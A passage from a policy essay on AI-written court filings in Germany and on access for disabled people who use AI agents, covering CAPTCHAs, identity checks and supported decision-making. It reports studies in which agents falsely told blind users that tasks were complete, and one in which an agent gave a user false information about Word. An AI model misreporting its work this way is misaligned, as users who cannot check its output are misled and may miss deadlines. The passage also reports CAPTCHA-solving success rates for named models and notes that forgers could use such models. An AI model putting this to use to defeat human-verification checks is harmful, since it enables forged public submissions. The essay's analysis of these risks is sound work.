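### German social courts

In Germany's social courts, where claimants rarely pay costs and do not need a lawyer, ordinary cases rose by 10% in 2025 and urgent applications by 47%, according to a survey reported in Walsroder Zeitung's *Sozialgerichte* (2026). An urgent application asks for a quick provisional order, for example to restore a benefit before the claimant loses her home. The 55% rise that some courts largely blamed on AI was therefore far from typical. Justiz NRW's *Geschäftsentwicklung der Klagen vor den Sozialgerichten* (2026) shows that new suits in North Rhine-Westphalia,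 the most populous state, rose by 9.3% to 66,308, still about a quarter below the 2018 level.

The increase has since accelerated. Sell reports that between January and July 2026, suits against job centers, which pay basic income support, were up 19% on the year before and urgent applications were up 125%. The president of the Federal Social Court warned in an interview with Rath (2026, *Künstliche Intelligenz vor Gericht*) that AI-driven urgent applications could block the courts.

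Courts explain the increase in different ways. In Sozialgericht Duisburg's *Pressebericht 2025* (2026), the court's president links the sudden jump in urgent cases in late 2025 largely to AI. Sozialgericht Gelsenkirchen's *Pressemappe 2026* (2026) lists changes in benefit law and the economy as well as AI. Courts do not count AI-written filings and claimants rarely label them, so the judges are relying on experience.

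Chatbots and financial hardship are probably both contributing to the jump in urgent cases. A chatbot may suggest an urgent application to someone who had never heard of one, and people who can't pay their rent have more reason to file one. The courts were still coping in 2025, at least in Duisburg, where the average case took 13.65 months, down from 14.8 the year before.

### More filings and false filings

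Someone can file a false lawsuit by naming a plaintiff who never agreed to it. These figures contain no evidence that this is happening, but the studies did not check for it. The steps Denise's claim went through also make filing such a lawsuit much harder than forging a comment.

A lawsuit can also contain invented facts or precedents. Judges have caught many examples, but these don't show how often it happens. Shah and Levy leave the study of made-up citations for future work. The German judges' association NRV (2026) notes that some AI-written submissions are wrong but courts still have to examine them carefully, which makes other claimants wait longer.

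Finally, an honest claim can simply be weak. Shah and Levy's figures on how cases ended are the best evidence about this. They cover self-represented cases that finished within 180 days:

| Outcome | Before AI | Since AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Dismissed by the judge** | About 60% | 63% |
| **Settled** | About 20% | 23% |
| **Lost by the self-represented party** | 19% | 13% |
| **Won by the self-represented party** | Under 1% | Under 1% |

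The number of such cases roughly doubled by mid-2025, but the dismissal rate stayed close to 60%. If judges had dismissed all the additional cases, the rate would have risen to about 80%. The new cases therefore seem about as strong as the old ones, though cases that take longer to resolve might turn out differently.

Claimants' success rate in Saxony also changed little. According to Medienservice Sachsen, they won 21.22% of the suits that the social courts there decided in 2025, down from 23.35% in 2024 and 26.34% in 2022, so the decline began before the 2025 surge. Sell adds that about a third of the suits against job centers that ended in 2025 led to a full or partial correction of the decision. Many of the people who sue, with or without AI, have been wrongly refused money.

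### Restricting one litigant or everybody

Courts have long been able to restrict people who abuse them. A US federal judge can order a litigant to get permission before filing another case. In the western states, the judge must first give the litigant a chance to respond, set out the record, find that the earlier filings were frivolous or harassing, and keep the order as narrow as the problem allows. California has a more mechanical test. Someone who loses five cases in seven years without a lawyer can be put on a statewide list of vexatious litigants.

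One man in Germany sent courts more than 180,000 pages through Mein Justizpostfach, an official online mailbox. The Berlin Administrative Court stopped him in November, according to beck-aktuell's *"Mein Justizpostfach": 800 Seiten pro Tag sind übertrieben* (2026). People open this mailbox with their government digital identity, so the man had already proved he was a real person. A credential doesn't prevent this kind of abuse, but it makes a limit easier to enforce, because he can't open another mailbox under an invented name.

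Orders like these don't restrict anyone else's access, but they only work against someone with a record of abuse. They do nothing about 18,000 additional people who each file one lawsuit, which is much closer to what the American figures show.

Some German officials therefore want a limit that applies to everybody. Deutschlandfunk's *Immer mehr KI-Klagen an Sozialgerichten* (2026) reports that Saxony and Hesse proposed a fee for the social courts at a meeting of state justice ministers in November, and that a welfare association objected. According to taz, the ministers called for measures against AI-generated urgent applications, possibly including a "protective fee".

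A woman whose benefits the job center had wrongly stopped would have to pay a filing fee when she had no money. A refund if she won would come too late, and a waiver would give the court one more application to decide. A fee might also do little to limit filings. Self-represented cases in US federal courts nearly doubled despite a $405 fee, although poor litigants can have it waived.

Banning AI agents from filing would be even less effective against the current surge, because in almost all the cases that Schmitz and colleagues collected, people submitted the AI-written text themselves. A ban on AI drafting would cover more filings, but a court that can't reliably recognize AI text would mostly catch the people who admitted using it. People who can afford a lawyer would lose little under either ban.

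Courts could instead limit the length of all filings, whoever wrote them, and let people ask for more pages when a case needs them. NRV proposes an online procedure that guides claimants through urgent and ordinary cases. If this procedure had fields for the decision being challenged, the date it arrived and the reason the claimant thinks it is wrong, a judge could find them without reading 20 pages, and a claimant's agent would have much less to write.

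## People who depend on assistive AI

Assistive AI is AI that a person uses to read, write, speak or navigate because of a disability or a similar barrier. For example, a blind man may need an agent to submit an online form if his screen reader, the software that reads web pages aloud, can't find the "submit" button. A simpler form would help most claimants, but it wouldn't solve his problem. Checks meant to stop forgers can shut out people who use assistive AI, even when they have agreed to every word the agent files.

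### Who may need an agent

Blind people usually move through a page in order, using the keyboard, and may have to get past 40 menu links before reaching the first question on a form. Someone with a tremor or a paralyzed arm may know all the answers but be unable to finish before the page times out. A person with a learning disability or early dementia may be sure she wants to keep her benefit and still get lost in a 20-page renewal form.

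Speech disabilities matter most at public meetings. Someone who types into a speaking device at ten words a minute can say 30 words in a three-minute slot, while most speakers would manage about 450. An agent could expand their notes into a full speech, but it might be unclear how much of the speech was theirs.

Other people struggle with the language. In a 2023 OECD survey, 28% of US adults scored at or below the lowest of five literacy levels, so a notice about a proposed regulation would probably be too hard for them. Others can read the form but can't log in. About one in ten US adults has no smartphone, according to the Pew Research Center. Researchers at the University of Maryland estimated from a 2023 survey that nearly 21 million voting-age citizens had no current driver's license.

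Schmitz and colleagues cite an estimate that about 1% of requests to Google's Gemini are for help dealing with government. That figure covers all users and does not show how many of them could have managed without the help.

Most of the detailed studies concern blind people. *More Than Just Access* (Dey, Saifuzzaman and Akter, 2026), based on interviews with 19 blind and low-vision people, found that AI was beginning to replace help from other people, such as a relative reading a label. Someone claiming a benefit could use AI to read their bank statements instead of showing them to a neighbor.

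Agents are less dependable when they have to operate the computer. In *Are We There Yet?* (2026), Kodandaram, Reddy and colleagues gave eight blind people an agent for three weeks and recorded 1,258 commands in 12 desktop programs. With GPT-5, the agent completed 52.5% of them, got partway through another 34% and failed at the rest. It once told a user, incorrectly, that Word had no setting for custom margins. Some participants avoided using it for banking, passwords or personal documents, the kind of task a benefit claim involves. GPT-5 is more than a year old, so current agents probably do better, but the study shows why a blind user can't simply trust an agent's report that it has finished.

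*Finding the Signal in the Noise* (2026) notes that AI saves blind people effort but gives them the new job of checking its output. *Morae* (2025) describes a week-long study of four blind and low-vision people, in which the researchers counted tasks that the agent wrongly reported as complete separately from tasks it left unfinished. The paper proposes that agents pause when the user has a choice to make. Someone whose agent wrongly reports that it has filed a benefit claim may not find out until after the deadline.

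### A human test that software can pass

Suppose Walter Brandt, a retired foundry worker, lives two streets from Lena Ortiz. He is blind from diabetes, and a stroke has slurred his speech and left him with one usable hand. He has a desktop computer with a screen reader but no smartphone. He wants to tell the air district that the smoke is worst after midnight, when he can smell it in his bedroom. His agent turns his short, halting dictation into a comment, reads it back to him and fills in the form.

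Suppose the district's website first asks Walter to pass a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to distinguish people from software. He can't see the pictures. In a survey of screen-reader users in the winter of 2023–24, WebAIM, an accessibility group at Utah State University, found that CAPTCHAs were "by far the most problematic barrier". A conference handout, *Top 12 Barriers*, puts them at almost double the second-ranked problem and suggests they may be even worse for people who use only a keyboard. The survey did not use a random sample, but such a large gap is unlikely to be an accident.

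An audio version may not help Walter much. *Aura-CAPTCHA* (2025) describes audio puzzles as frustrating and still vulnerable to speech-recognition software. People who are both deaf and blind can't use audio puzzles either. Information Matters' *Can CAPTCHA be more accessible* (2022) adds that CAPTCHAs exclude many people who don't speak English.

Meanwhile, software has become good at solving CAPTCHAs. *HLL* (Song, Su et al., 2026) tested eight AI models on ten kinds of CAPTCHA, with the models clicking and dragging as a person would. On the basic versions, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 90% of the time and GPT-5.4 70%. If a site allows three independent attempts, a model with a 70% success rate gets through about 97% of the time. The weakest model averaged only 9.4%, but a forger would choose a stronger one. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models than Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4.

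The models did worse on cluttered pages, and worse still when the test also checked how they moved and clicked. A website could therefore keep out more software by requiring natural-looking movements, but this might also keep out Walter, who uses the keyboard with one hand and might not produce any mouse movements. *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* (2026), which proposes harder puzzles to stop agents, acknowledges that CAPTCHAs may burden disabled people disproportionately.

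Walter's agent could try to solve the CAPTCHA for him, but he may not want to defeat a security check on a government website. His agent may also refuse. OpenAI's early browsing agent, Operator, handed CAPTCHAs back to its users. A forger can choose software that will solve it, so the CAPTCHA may well stop Walter and let the forger through.

GSA tried to avoid this problem on Regulations.gov. According to its *Modernizing eRulemaking* (2020), GSA tested reCAPTCHA with assistive technology before using it and offered a telephone helpdesk during business hours. This is better than offering no alternative to the puzzle, but someone who gets stuck on the evening of the deadline can't call until the next day.

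### Identity, consent and AI-text checks

Walter let his driver's license expire when he stopped driving. If the district accepts only current identification, he fails the identity check before anyone considers his comment. Even with a current license, he might have to photograph it, line up his face inside an oval he can't see and type a code sent to a phone he doesn't own. An iris scan could be impossible for somebody with artificial eyes, and a personhood credential in a wallet app doesn't help anyone without a suitable phone.

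NIST's identity guidelines describe a useful exception for people who can't meet the usual requirements. A trained "trusted referee" can decide their case, and someone who knows the applicant can vouch for them. Walter's former union or a social worker could vouch for him. But the exception only helps if applicants learn about it on the website before they give up, and if someone answers when they call.

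Suppose Walter reaches the page where he must approve the text. He has to listen to all of it, whereas a sighted person can check the docket number at a glance and compare the page with her draft. If the button has no label, his screen reader may just say "button". The timing check suggested earlier, which asks people to confirm again if they approve a long comment within seconds, could also flag him wrongly, because some blind people listen to speech much faster than others can follow.

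His agent could read the page to him, but the same software wrote the comment, so he might never know if it had slanted the text or misread the page. The authorization server should therefore provide the text in a form that his ordinary screen reader can handle, or read it to him over the telephone. He could approve it by pressing a key, since speech recognition struggles with his slurred voice.

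Finally, the district runs its AI-text detector, which correctly flags Walter's comment because a model wrote most of the sentences. If the district discards flagged comments, it would reject his because he used the help he needed, even though the comment is his own. Detector errors, like those found in the studies described earlier, would add to the problem for people writing in a second language.

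Several fairly good checks can together exclude a lot of people. If each of the four checks let through 90% of people in Walter's position, and the failures were independent, only about 66% would pass all four. An agency that measured each check separately might think it was doing well.

### Duties under US disability law

Title II of the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) covers state and local governments, including Walter's air district. Federal agencies have similar duties under the Rehabilitation Act. In 2024 the Department of Justice adopted the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG) 2.1, Level AA, as the standard for state and local government websites and apps. The department's *Extension of Compliance Dates for Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability* (2026) gave those governments another year to comply. The federal health department gave a similar extension to organizations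 it funds, such as hospitals and state health programs, according to the law firm Duane Morris (2026).

| Who must comply | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| State and local governments with 50,000 people or more | April 24, 2026 | April 26, 2027 |
| Smaller governments, and special districts of any size | April 26, 2027 | April 26, 2028 |
| Organizations funded by the health department, with 15 employees or more | May 11, 2026 | May 11, 2027 |
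| Organizations funded by the health department, with fewer than 15 employees | May 10, 2027 | May 10, 2028 |

Despite its size, the South Coast air district would probably count as a special district and so have until 2028 to comply. The department said it delayed the deadlines because it had overestimated governments' staffing and technology, and because generative AI can't yet reliably repair inaccessible pages at scale. Before the delay, the National Federation of the Blind had argued that the rule already reflected 14 years of discussion and compromise. The dates could move again because the department is considering changing the substance of the rule. *Extended ADA Title II deadline demands a focus on procurement* (Sims, 2026) nevertheless warned governments in November that the new timeline was tight.

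During the delay, public bodies must still meet their older duty to make online services accessible, but the department acknowledges that disabled people may have to request an accessible version of a document and wait for it. For Walter, that wait could last longer than the comment period. Existing ADA rules also require public bodies to make reasonable changes to ordinary procedures, unless the changes would fundamentally alter the service. The rules forbid eligibility requirements that tend to screen out disabled people, unless those requirements are necessary. An agency that required a CAPTCHA and offered no alternative would have trouble showing that the CAPTCHA was necessary, particularly now that software can pass it.

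The Bureau of Internet Accessibility's *How To Make CAPTCHA Accessible To Everyone* explains that WCAG 2.1 allows CAPTCHAs if a site offers alternatives for different senses. A site with one picture puzzle and one audio puzzle could meet that requirement and still exclude someone who is deaf and blind, or someone with dementia who can see and hear the puzzles but can't solve them.

The law is less clear on whether an agency must accept an AI agent. Under the ADA's communication rules, a public body must give "primary consideration" to the kind of help a disabled person asks for, but it may provide something else that works equally well. So the district could probably refuse Walter's agent if a staff member took down his comment accurately by phone before the deadline. Refusing the agent without offering him an alternative would be much harder to defend.

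### Support with a decision

Disability law in many other countries starts from Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities. The article recognizes that disabled people have legal capacity, meaning the power to hold rights and make legally effective decisions, on an equal basis with others. It also requires governments to give them access to the support they need to exercise that capacity. The United States signed the convention in 2009 but has not ratified it, so Article 12 does not bind US agencies. Some US states, starting with Texas in 2015, have passed laws with a similar aim. These laws let disabled people formally choose someone to help them understand and communicate decisions.

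A supporter helps a person decide but, unlike someone with a power of attorney, has no authority to decide in the person's place. Suppose a woman with a learning disability has to choose between two housing benefits. Her supporter might explain each one in short sentences, ask what matters to her and help her tell the office her decision. The woman makes the choice, even if the supporter would have chosen differently.

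An AI agent could do some of this work, and it could explain the same rule as many times as needed. But Article 12 requires safeguards that respect the person's "rights, will and preferences" and protect her from conflicts of interest and undue influence. The safeguards must be proportionate and subject to regular independent review. An agent whose developer earns a commission when users choose a particular housing provider would be a poor supporter, even if it explained the options clearly.

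Guidance issued in 2014 by the UN committee that monitors the convention says that an unusual way of communicating must not stop anyone from getting support, even if few people understand it. It also says that governments must let third parties verify a supporter's identity and challenge the supporter if they believe he is not following the person's wishes. A delegation token could help them verify identity by naming the agent and its operator. It could not show whether the woman understood her options, so an official who doubted that she did would have to ask her in a way she could answer.

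### When the helper's words replace the person's

Facilitated communication shows how badly support can go wrong even when everyone means well. A helper steadies the hand or arm of a person who can't speak while the person points to letters or types. The method spread through the United States in the early 1990s, after people who had never shown any sign of literacy seemed to produce fluent sentences, which convinced many parents and helpers that it worked.

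Researchers then tested who was writing. Wheeler, Jacobson and colleagues published one of the best-known studies in 1993, on 12 people with autism and nine helpers. They showed each person a picture to name, while the helper saw the same picture, a different one or none. The typed answers were correct only when both had seen the same picture. When the pictures differed, the pair sometimes named the one only the helper had seen. The helpers were apparently guiding the typing without realizing it. Some typed messages had accused relatives of abuse, with terrible consequences for families. The American Speech-Language-Hearing Association now calls the technique discredited and says nobody should use it.

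This evidence does not apply to people who type or select words without anyone touching or steering them, however slowly. But an AI model can also make someone appear to say things they didn't mean. Suppose a woman with aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, enters "smoke bad night". A model could turn this into "The smoke is bad at night", or into three paragraphs demanding that the foundry close. She may approve the long version because it sounds impressive, or because rejecting it takes effort.

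One advantage of software over a human helper is that it can keep the original words. The district could accept "smoke bad night" alongside the longer comment and give the short version more weight if the two conflicted. The software could also offer her several sentences that differ in substance, including one that opposes the smoke limits and one that means "none of these". Asking again with the order changed would show whether she tends to choose whatever comes first.

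The makers of such tools should also test them the way researchers tested facilitated communication. They could show users something the software cannot access, then check whether the text describes it correctly. An agency should not require individual commenters to take this test, because a disabled resident would then have to prove her competence before commenting about smoke, while her neighbors would not.

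### Help with voting

US election law has a safeguard that is fairly easy to adapt. Under Section 208 of the Voting Rights Act, a voter who needs help because of blindness, disability or inability to read or write can choose anyone to help her except her employer, her union or someone acting for either. These exceptions exclude people who might have power over her livelihood.

An air district could apply the same idea to agents. Walter could use any agent he liked, unless its operator had a direct interest in the docket. If the foundry gave free agents to its workers and pensioners, the district could refuse comments filed through those agents and offer the people using them another way to comment. This rule would not catch every hidden sponsor, but it would deal with the most obvious pressure and wouldn't require the district to judge Walter's abilities.

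Section 208 has also led to a dispute over how many voters one person may help. Arkansas prohibits anyone except election officials from helping more than six. A federal judge ruled in 2022 that this limit conflicted with Section 208, but in 2025 an appeals court decided that private groups could not sue to enforce that section. Such a limit may keep one person from influencing the votes of a whole nursing home, but it may also leave some residents without the only helper they trust.

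### Three cases under SB 1159

California will face a similar question about volume under SB 1159, which protects a person's use of AI for her own engagement if the amount is reasonably consistent with "ordinary participation". This limit also applies to assistive technology, so people with disabilities are not exempt.

Walter's comment is the easy case. He is a natural person, the comment is his own engagement, and submitting one comment is ordinary. It should not matter that the model wrote most of the sentences or that the agent submitted them, since the clause expressly covers autonomous agents.

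Suppose Nadia, a blind disability advocate, uses an agent to send a records request to each of 50 California cities in one month, asking how they test their websites with screen readers. Most residents never send a records request, so if "ordinary" means what the average resident does, Nadia has exceeded the limit. But the condition would not apply to a sighted colleague who typed the same requests by hand, because she would not have used AI.

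Nadia would also find it hard to avoid AI. SB 1159 defines it as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs, which probably covers modern dictation software and tools that describe images. A limit based on the average resident would therefore restrict her because of the tools her disability requires. It would be fairer to compare her with other advocates, for whom 50 requests in a month seem ordinary. If a city refused her request, she could also argue that the ADA required it to make a reasonable exception. Her case would be weaker if she sent all 50 to one small town, but even then the town could ask her to narrow them.

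The third case is a legal clinic that helps 300 tenants request inspection records for their own buildings, all in the same week and from the same internet address. The clinic has sent an unusual number of requests, though each tenant has made only one. As with the campaign letters, the city should count the tenants separately if each one agreed, and signed permissions would help show that they did. If the clinic had used AI to file requests for tenants it had never asked, it would probably have broken the ban on false representation.

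The clinic's disabled clients could also argue that its help is itself assistive technology, because SB 1159's definition includes services that directly help a disabled person choose, obtain or use such technology. Tenants who need help because they can't read English well would not fall under that definition, but the clause protects anyone's use of AI, with assistive technology as one example. The clinic could avoid the problem by filing one request for all 300 buildings in its own name. That would save the city work, though some tenants might prefer to file their own request and keep the right to challenge a refusal.

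### Keeping a way in

Agencies should keep a route that does not require a computer, and that route has to be equivalent to the online one. The paper route for commenting on the Justice Department's website accessibility rule fell short of this. People could comment through Regulations.gov or have their comments delivered by hand or courier to an office in Washington. A blind resident of Fresno who couldn't use the website would have had to arrange and pay for a courier. An equivalent route would let her comment by ordinary mail or telephone, with the same deadline and consideration as an online comment.

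Forgers could also use the telephone and mail. The telephone is riskier now that AI can speak convincingly. Mail is less attractive for mass forgery because a first-class stamp alone costs more than the broadband campaign paid per fake comment.

Human helpers are valuable to people who don't trust software or can't explain their needs to it. A librarian can notice that someone has misunderstood a letter, and a helper with a known employer is easier to hold responsible. But a human helper sees the person's bank statements and diagnosis, is available only at certain hours, and may have opinions about the claim. Some people use AI because they are tired of asking other people for help. Agencies should therefore pay for human helpers without making them the only alternative to an inaccessible website.

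Nobody should have to disclose a disability to use an agent. If only disabled people could use one, Walter would have to describe his condition to an air regulator, and perhaps produce a doctor's letter, before he could comment on smoke, and someone with an undiagnosed learning disability would have no letter to produce. Comments are also often public, and the Justice Department warns in its own rulemaking that it may post personal information without redaction. A better rule would let everyone use an agent on the same terms and check whether the person authorized the comment. People may still need to mention a disability when requesting an accommodation, such as more time, but the agency could record that request separately from the comment.

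An agency should let people respond before it rejects their submission. It could keep the comment on file with its original arrival time, explain which check it failed, and allow perhaps ten days for a correction. A person should review the response, rather than the software that flagged the comment. The notice must reach people in a form they can use, and the appeal must not require the same CAPTCHA.

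Silence should not count as an admission of forgery, as with the confirmation messages described earlier. A benefit office also should not reject a new claim just because the claimant failed an online identity check. If she has missed two messages, someone should phone or write to her, because the people who find the check hardest to pass will often have the most trouble appealing.
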